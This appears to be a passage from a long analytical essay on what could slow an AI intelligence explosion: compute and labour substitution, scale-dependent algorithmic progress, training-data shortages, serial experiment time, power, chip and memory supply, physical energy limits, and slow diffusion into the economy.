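| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Limit as labour grows forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
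| 2 | 266 times | none |

Whenever σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and compute alone sets the limit.

This limit applies to the pace of research and doesn't cap what AI can eventually do. Suppose σ is 0.7, automation immediately raises research effort to the fivefold limit, and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 2/3 (equivalent to r = 1.5 if λ = 1). If software quality would otherwise have doubled in six months, the first doubling now takes about five weeks, and each later one takes 1.59 times as long as the one before. The first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about a year and a half, and the next five take more than fifteen years. A shortage of compute could therefore end an explosion but still allow a very large burst of progress first.

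Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, run from about 0.45 to 0.87 elsewhere in the economy. If they applied to AI research, they would limit the speed-up to between 2 and 100 times. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, doubts that they do. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he points out that the estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by many thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, while automated researchers might be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as their company's best. Long-run estimates of σ also tend to be higher,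 perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever has become cheap, which fast AI researchers might do in days.

Davidson guesses that σ for AI research lies between about 0.83 and 1, which would put the limit at 32 times today's pace or higher. He gave a 10–40% chance that better software could raise effective training compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. This is one person's judgement, which he published as a rough note. He considers a limit below ten times implausible, but nobody has run the experiment, so he relied on thinking through what abundant researchers could do and on asking people in the field.

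### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and training compute. Over that decade compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. The more easily companies could substitute compute for researchers, the more their compute per employee should have risen in response, so the slope of compute per employee against wages relative to compute prices is an estimate of σ.

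The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value the two are strong substitutes, and an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips is possible if the returns to research effort (r) are high enough.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second specification, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models more than they need raw compute. They divided research compute by the compute in frontier training runs to count how many such experiments each company could afford. Individual calculations got cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they have no good alternative. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18.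 A negative σ is impossible in theory, so the sensible reading is zero, which means that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, an explosion with a fixed stock of chips requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

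Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had to infer many wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and their headcounts include sales and operations staff. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second specification, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also means that, once the regression controls for training compute, headcount is the only part of compute per employee that still varies, so the −0.10 mostly reflects hiring. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

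The first estimate is also fragile, dropping from 2.58 to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The paper describes the results of its robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 is above 1 and 0.89 is below it. With equal weights, 0.89 would still allow a speed-up of about 300 times, so the difference might take a long time to show in practice.

The study establishes that cheap AI labour can make up for scarce compute if small experiments remain informative as frontier models grow, but not if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues also regard which condition holds as the open question, and they ask for better data, much of which only the companies have.

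### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Davidson has two replies to the second specification. First, researchers might extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the company's compute. Second, for a decade, training runs grew faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. He argues that progress should have slowed if those experiments were essential, but algorithms kept improving.

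His historical argument looks weaker once the improvement is traced to its sources. An earlier estimate held that better training methods let a model of a given quality be trained with 22,000 times fewer calculations in 2023 than in 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind this gain. They removed well-known techniques from a small language model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the techniques saved less than half the compute. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even after adding published estimates for techniques they couldn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

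Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM. In small experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating from these results gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels and about a 350-fold advantage at 2023 levels. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text multiplied the gain by a further 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

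So the seemingly steady supply of new ideas may have been largely one idea from 2017, which became more valuable every year as companies bought more chips. If so, the growth in training runs could have masked the slowdown that Davidson expected. He concedes in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute, the estimate of r should halve too, and that this "could very plausibly block" a software explosion. Halving the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95, all too low for progress to accelerate.

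The evidence suggests that algorithms improve about half as fast when compute is held fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, in which algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew. With compute fixed at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that slower progress came from the transformer.

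Scarce compute could also prevent researchers from recognising a good idea. James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, discusses this problem for automated researchers with small experiment budgets in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast conversation with Davidson. A technique that would cut the cost of a giant model by 99% may look mediocre in every model that these researchers have enough compute to train. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some techniques might make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a sensible researcher testing only small models would discard them.

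Chan and colleagues' own experiments also give some support to the other side. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), which is tiny by current standards, yet the transformer's lead was already visibly widening. Someone who tested an idea at several small sizes could spot such a trend early from its slope, but a small error in the slope becomes a large error at the scale of frontier models. Chan and colleagues cite the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 as a successful extrapolation from very small models. Those same laws led companies to misjudge how much text to train on, partly because the experiments behind them were too small, and other researchers didn't correct them until 2022. Over much of the relevant range, following them would have wasted less than a factor of ten in compute, which is expensive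 but didn't stop the field.

Gundlach's result also warrants caution because it extrapolates from very small models across several orders of magnitude. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The result also covers only the period up to 2023, before companies began training models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its successes. Forethought's *Notes* expects this kind of training to depend on scale too, but finds no conclusive evidence.

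The *Notes* also gives a counterargument. If each large increase in compute opens up a new stock of ideas, it is hard to predict from past progress how many ideas the next stock will contain. There might be far more to discover in an explosion that began after training runs had grown another 100,000-fold than in one that began today. Scale dependence would then come close to capping what software alone can do with a fixed supply of chips, but it would only delay a company that can keep adding chips.

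### Running out of things to learn from

Language models have learned mostly from text that people put on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of such text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts can fill some of the gap by writing demonstrations, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system that is better than they are.

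In mathematics and programming, companies have found a way round the limits on training data. A model produces many attempts at a problem, software checks which ones are correct, and the model trains on the results. This works because checking a proof or running a program takes much less work than writing one. AI research benefits partly from the same advantage, since an AI agent can change a piece of training code, run it and see whether the new model does better. In biology, the check might be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks and gives an ambiguous result.

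In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026 by the news site Transformer, Tom Reed argues that a lack of data will slow even AI research. Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, says the job consists of many skills that people learn through experience, such as judging which experiments are promising, coordinating dozens of research projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done, so even a system that learned more efficiently from data would lack the data it needed.

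Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He thinks getting started would take months of recording, the first attempt would fail, and the company would then need more time to learn how to use the new kind of data. Delays like these could lengthen an explosion by several years.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for several leading AI companies, and he sees the shortage first-hand. Training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their inputs requires experts in attacking AI systems, and his company can find few good ones to hire. He thinks rushing the work would produce "slop". He has some interest in the shortage because his firm sells what is scarce, but the AI companies support his account by spending billions of dollars a year on outside data.

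Davidson's September 2026 article divides the data problem into quantity, quality and coverage. He is least worried about quantity, because better software means getting the same ability from less data as well as less compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Davidson expects data quality to become a problem. Companies currently improve their data by extracting what human experts already know. Above the level of the best humans there is nothing left to extract, so AI systems will have to think for a long time to produce better examples than any they have seen. Davidson calls this level the "human-quality ceiling", but he expects it only to delay progress once, when AI passes it. He adds that companies are already close to this level in many areas, and that if software progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

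Davidson argues that when AI invents a replacement for the transformer, it may be worse at using its own invention than at using the transformer. AI systems understand the transformer well because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it, and a new design will have no tutorials. An AI system could write them itself, but that would add work that AI research doesn't require today, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax".

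He argues that neither of these would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. At r = 1.5, each doubling of software quality takes 0.79 times as long as the last. If every doubling took 50% longer, that ratio would stay the same, and ten doublings would take 3.3 years instead of 2.2. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

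The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the handicap staying the same size. If good training data becomes harder to produce with each generation, perhaps because answers beyond human ability take longer to verify, each doubling is slowed by a larger factor than the last. That has the same effect as a lower r, and a low enough r stops the acceleration. Davidson gives a plausible reason to expect a constant handicap (new techniques have no tutorials at first, whichever generation invents them), but no measurements.

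Davidson and Reed disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Davidson accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of computer code to learn from but very little data showing good research judgement. Much of what Reed describes concerns this stage. They disagree about what happens afterwards. Davidson expects automated researchers to discover a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, after which a thousand volunteers per occupation could record 300 years of experience in four months. Reed thinks automated researchers would probably be worst at inventing new learning methods. Both would class the data limit as a delay, but Davidson expects it to last months or perhaps a year or two, while Reed expects several years.

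### Work that has to happen in order

Even with unlimited chips and data, a researcher would still have to wait for the result of one experiment before designing the next. The longest wait is for training runs, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such processes would slow an intelligence explosion. To shorten the wait, companies can train existing models further or look for ways to reach the same ability with less training, but nobody knows how far either approach can go. Ord's condition for truly runaway growth is that the length of each cycle shrinks towards zero, which would require eliminating almost all of the waiting.

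The standard growth equation allows for researchers getting in each other's way, but it sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. At λ = 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times faster, and a trillion times as many would make it a million times faster. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers using today's tools could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to think of an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

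He therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up work and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools can put to use.

AI experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth, because many calculations can't begin until earlier ones have finished. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work. A million copies of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. But AI systems can share code and results instantly and don't need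 years of training, so automation could bring a large one-off improvement in coordination.

The outcome depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the technology as a whole, there is a slower explosion. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell expects automating research to produce an explosion in most cases. He argues that nobody can work out the timing from historical growth rates, because there used to be so few researchers that the limits of coordination rarely mattered.

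He also proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how much they achieve in a fixed time. Companies could run a version of this test now.

Companies can't use money to eliminate the wait for experiments and training runs to finish, in the way that they can use it to buy more chips. The wait is also fairly predictable. If every new generation of models needs a three-month training run, governments and safety researchers can count on roughly three months between generations, unless companies find ways to make large gains without one.

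### What AI researchers think is missing

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the largest recent set of interviews on this subject. It covers 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, interviewed in August and September 2025. In 16 of the interviews, participants mentioned constraints that could limit or change the path to automated AI research. Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some of those who named compute saw it as an engineering problem that more spending would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

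Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two said that AI systems can produce any number of ideas and that the hard part is telling which ones are good. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The student added that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, whereas research depends on the exceptions.

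These numbers reflect which worries came to mind, and are weak evidence of which limit would constrain research first. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the one in seven or so who took part were not a random sample. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the technology but also had a stronger motive to believe in it.

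The interviews are also more than a year old. Other evidence on how well AI systems handle the hard parts of research is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite a June 2025 paper in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which ideas would succeed. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days. They know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest of the research.

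A task that only people can do limits the speed of the whole process, but the limit rises if AI gradually learns the task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by giving better technology two effects: each chip does more AI research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. With the first effect alone, the human tasks soon limit the overall pace. If each doubling of the technology also halves the human share, the maximum speedup, which is tenfold when people do 10% of the work, rises to 20-fold after one doubling and 40-fold after two. The rate at which the human share shrinks therefore matters more than its current size.

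A task of this kind would permanently limit AI research only if it were essential to that research and no AI system could ever do it. The interviews offer little support for that. Sixteen included technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Most of the doubters seem to have meant that such growth would be delayed.

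## Power, chips and heat as limits on building more AI

A company that wants more compute needs both chips and data centres to run them in. An AI data centre is a group of warehouse-sized buildings full of chips, with cooling equipment outside and a power supply big enough for a city. Shortages of power, memory and chips already limit how many a company can build in the next few years. Physics also limits how little energy a computation can use and how much heat the planet can shed, but at present rates AI is decades away from reaching those limits.

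### From order to operation

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November was Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), compared with the roughly 800 MW that San Diego uses on average. In September the largest site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 MW. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

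A site like this needs thousands of advanced AI chips. Nvidia and others design them, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and each takes months to make. TSMC then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging, which needs its own production lines. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in large quantities. Each gigabyte takes up roughly three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory, so AI orders helped cause a memory shortage that began in late 2025 and spread to phones and laptops. New memory factories will ease the shortage but take years to build.

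The data centre itself can be built quickly. Giga Energy broke ground on a 60 MW site in Texas in July 2026 and expects to finish it in less than eight months by making much of it in a factory, according to CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center*.

Connecting a large site to the grid usually takes longer. Colossus 2 started up in January 2026, but the local utility announced its grid connection only late that year (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). SpaceX had turned to gas turbines instead. It holds a permit for 41 of them, with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts (GW, or thousand megawatts). Environmental groups are fighting the permit in court. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), developers of the largest campuses proposed in 2025 also intend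 to build and run their own off-grid power supplies. This avoids the wait for a grid connection, but companies then have to wait for turbines, and in 2025 buyers of the largest models faced waits of several years.

It is hard to tell from grid connection requests how much new demand will arrive. By August 2026, developers had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to connect projects totalling more than 474 GW, mostly data centres. The grid's record peak is a little over 90 GW. The state's chief utility regulator said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", and in September ERCOT put only 66.4 GW in its top tier, though that is still nearly three quarters of the record peak.

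Texas also paused much of this construction. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect, and ERCOT stopped approving the start-up of those that need 75 MW or more. In September Abbott halted their environmental permits too. Permits resumed in November, but as of 28 November nobody had found a public notice lifting ERCOT's own pause, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Many people had nonetheless taken the return of permits to mean that the freeze was over. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December. The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, campaigned on an immediate moratorium, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

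Power shortages are mostly local. A country can have plenty of electricity overall but few places where a gigawatt is available next year and residents don't object to a data centre. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours, or just under 3%, in 2030. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), data centres used 4.4% of electricity in the United States in 2023, and a government-backed study projected 6.7% to 12% for 2028. It also cites a Gallup poll from March in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their own area.

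Companies also have to pay for all this. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists a capital cost of $39.3 billion for New Carlisle, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Its figures for other sites give almost exactly the same rate, so Epoch AI probably calculates cost from power, and $38 billion per gigawatt works best as a rule of thumb.

Electricity for an AI chip costs much less than the chip. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that running an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity, while the chip cost $30,000. A company that has already bought its chips will therefore pay far above the normal price for power rather than leave them idle, which helps explain the turbines in Memphis.

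*Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) lists weak returns on investment among the barriers to further growth, along with shortages of data and energy. It cites an estimate that some of the largest technology companies needed roughly $600 billion of annual revenue to break even on their data centres and were about $500 billion short. The largest data centre has become about ten times as powerful since the paper was written, so investors evidently tolerated the gap. They might not tolerate it forever, and a loss of confidence would slow construction much faster than a shortage of transformers would.

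### If the largest site doubled every year

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. The table projects the same growth from the September record of about 0.95 GW. For comparison, American power demand averages about 480 GW. Costs are calculated at $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Years after September 2026 | Power of the largest site | Share of average US demand | Capital cost |
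|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 GW | 0.2% | $36 billion |
| 3 | 7.6 GW | 1.6% | $290 billion |
| 5 | 30 GW | 6% | $1.2 trillion |
| 8 | 240 GW | 51% | $9.2 trillion |

Cooling and other overheads would add 20% to 40% to the power. After five years, one site would draw a third of Texas's record peak demand. After eight, it would use half as much electricity as the United States does now and cost nearly a third of annual US GDP. At least five companies would want such a site.

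The first limit AI growth will reach is the power supply at a single site, and it may already be reaching it. To stay on trend, the largest site would need about 3 GW by spring 2028. The largest that Epoch AI tracks for that date is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 GW. SpaceX has proposed a campus of up to 6 GW in Cochise County, Arizona, which would catch up with the trend if all of it were running by spring 2029. The project still lacks county approval, would involve $3.6 billion of grid upgrades and may need gas turbines in the meantime, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

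Computing power has grown faster than electrical power because each generation of chips does more with the same electricity. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But Epoch AI expects no site to be much more powerful than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expects two giant sites in Iowa and Louisiana to open and bring the record back to the trend. On 30 October, Epoch AI cut the projected computing power of the Iowa site, QTS Cedar Rapids, by almost 40%, which weakens the forecast of a return to the trend.

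Companies can get round the limits of one location by linking several, though this is still uncommon and nobody has done it with the very largest training runs. A limit on the largest site therefore doesn't limit AI as a whole. The next limits would be the supply of generating equipment and investors' willingness to pay, and growth would probably reach them between the third and last rows of the table. It could then continue more slowly. If the largest site's power doubled every two years instead of every year, it would still be more than five times as large after five years.

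### Better software and robot builders

AI companies can get more out of existing data centers by improving their software, which needs no planning permission. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model, a 1 GW site can do the work of 2 GW as soon as the company adopts it. Companies can also move chips from serving paying customers to research, and there are many chips to move. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s sold by the end of 2025, and the largest single site holds about a twentieth of them.

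Replacing old chips also helps. In Epoch AI's data, the Lake Mariner site, which uses Google's TPU v7 chips for Anthropic, gets nearly 1.8 times as much computing from each megawatt as New Carlisle does. New Carlisle could increase its computing by more than half without any extra electricity if its owner could get the chips.

These are good reasons to doubt that a power shortage would stop AI progress, but weaker reasons to expect progress to continue at the same pace, because work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that algorithms improve more slowly when compute stops growing.

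The more ambitious reply is that AI could speed up construction itself. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call this an industrial explosion in their 2025 essay of that name. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the robots and factories together could copy themselves about once a year using existing physical technology. Eventually, they argue, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. This last stage is far more speculative, and the argument for it rests on experience curves and comparisons with living things.

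Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for robots from government statistics. He used the 2017 US tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore, electricity and machining used to make aluminium, and assumed that machines did all the work. Such an economy can make its own workers, so it can put nearly all its output into expanding instead of consuming most of it. Binder then calculated the fastest rate at which every industry could grow together. Output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people kept half the output for themselves, it doubled every 20 months.

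The calculation assumes no new technology, and Binder shows that several obvious objections change the result little. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive has little effect because they are a small part of total output, and mining is only about 1%. Giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers.

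But the tables average over whole industries, and shortages tend to occur in particular parts. Machinery can look ample in them while one component is almost impossible to get. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) looked for such components and found that most were plentiful. The exception was precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. World production would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, even if every other buyer went without. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

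Denain and Rivière also examined sudden jumps in demand for complex products, such as tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. In the most comparable cases, annual growth multipliers rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. New factories take six to nine months at best in China and usually two years or more in the West. If demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that exceeding 15 million would take unusual luck.

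In Binder's model of the transition, robot production reaches tens of millions a year within a few years. This conflicts with Denain and Rivière's study, but less than it seems. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, which Binder's result depends on. They are describing the slow start that comes before the period Binder describes. Neither study has evidence about how long that slow start would last.

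An industrial explosion requires AI that can already do any human job, including operating a robot, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. The explosion therefore can't relieve the shortages that companies face before such AI exists. Electricity would also be among the slowest industries to respond. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If data centres started at 5% of American electricity and their demand doubled every year, they would need all of it in under seven years, even with generation growing at that rate.

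### How much room physics leaves

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it leaves it in a known state whichever it was before, so two possibilities become one, and the lost disorder has to reappear somewhere else as heat. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

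Switching one logic gate in a modern chip takes between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, according to figures Ho and colleagues collected. This is roughly 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum.

Ordinary chips won't reach the minimum energy use, because random thermal motion would keep flipping bits at that level. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage needs 10 to 100 times more energy. Chips also spend much of their energy moving information. Sending a bit across a chip takes about 600 × 10^-15 joules, several times more than switching a typical gate.

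To find a more realistic limit for CMOS, the technology in nearly all current chips, Ho and colleagues wrote the energy of one arithmetic operation as

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first part is the energy of switching N transistors at Q joules each. The second is the energy of charging the wires between them, which depends on the wires' capacitance per metre (C), their length (L) and the square of the voltage (V), so halving the voltage cuts this energy by three quarters. But at very low voltages, a transistor's on and off states are hard to distinguish. Ho and colleagues chose an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each quantity (0.1 to 0.6 volts, for instance, when today's chips use about 0.7) and had a computer try a large number of combinations.

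The central estimate is that there is room for about a 200-fold improvement in efficiency over the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, the 200-fold gain would take about 21 years from the H100's release in 2022, and newer chips have already achieved part of it. A 30 GW site with chips 200 times as efficient as the H100 could do about 6,000 times as much computing as today's largest site could do with H100s, before any improvement in software.

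This limit applies to one way of building chips. The study leaves out optical, analogue and reversible computing. Reversible computing avoids Landauer's minimum by not erasing information, and it recovers most of the energy instead of losing it as heat. Nobody has made a reversible processor that competes with ordinary ones, and the approach might never be practical.

All the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's capacity to get rid of this heat will become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. It exempts solar and wind power because they redirect energy that was already arriving from the Sun, whereas nuclear and fossil fuels add new heat. The essay's equations include an upper limit, but it does not give its value.

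The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap about 3 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. To add heat directly at the same rate, people would have to release about 1,500 terawatts, or some 75 times all the energy they use now. Data centres used an average of about 0.05 terawatts in 2024, so they could grow about 30,000-fold before their heat alone matched the effect of those gases today. That is only 15 doublings, so Zhu and Zhu are right that decades of exponential growth would reach that level. The table's 240 GW site would still be thousands of times too small. If the electricity came from gas, carbon dioxide would become a serious problem much earlier, because over its lifetime in the air it traps far more heat than burning the gas releases.

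Zhu and Zhu also suggest that AI could offset its own energy use by cutting waste elsewhere in the economy, perhaps saving ten joules for every joule it uses. They give ship routing as an example but no measurement for the whole economy, and they acknowledge that people tend to use such savings to produce more. Moving data centres into space would keep their heat off the Earth. But space has no air or water to carry heat away, so large orbital data centres would need radiators covering several square kilometres.

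Physics rules out indefinite growth at today's pace, but not machines far more capable than people. On Earth, the power used for AI couldn't keep doubling every year much beyond the 2040s unless almost all of it came from sunlight and wind, and even their supply would eventually fall short. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 1 GW data centre that matched its efficiency could run the equivalent of 50 million brains. Current chips are nowhere near that efficient at most of what brains do, and nobody knows how close engineers can get. They may not need to get close, because the same data centre could power a few thousand systems that each outperformed the best human experts, even if each used thousands of times as much power as a brain.

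## From capability to widespread use

Even if the chips arrive and AI research keeps accelerating, new systems would change little outside the companies that built them until other people started using them. Hospitals, banks and government departments are slow to change how they work, and some researchers expect this to keep the effects of AI gradual however fast the technology improves.

The most developed version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They also accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model is evidence for or against their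 view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they found it strange that interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people.

### Four stages between a model and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and diffusion, which spreads the products through firms, institutions and everyday habits. Their guide divides diffusion into two stages because a person can learn to use a tool long before an organisation or a law adapts to it. The table follows Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, which give each stage its own measure and speed limits.

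| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Software personalised for each user | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

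Self-driving cars show how slow innovation can be. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more places and collect more data, which led to better software. This took over two decades because a crash can kill someone, so companies had to expand driving cautiously in each round. Many firms also have a lot of unwritten knowledge, so AI may have to go through a similar loop in each industry, or even in each firm.

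Hospitals have good reasons to be cautious too. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

Even a capable and reliable system may not replace the people who do the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points to projections that the profession will grow for decades, and says this doesn't seem to be due to any identifiable ability that radiologists have and AI lacks.

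Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* questions how much AI has to learn in the field. It reads the essay to mean that every round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. But a system that became extremely good at tasks it can practise in a laboratory, such as programming, might pick up general skills that let it learn other jobs with little feedback. It would then have much less to learn from each industry. Reorganisation and legal change would still take as long as before, because they depend on people.

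### Forty years of electric motors

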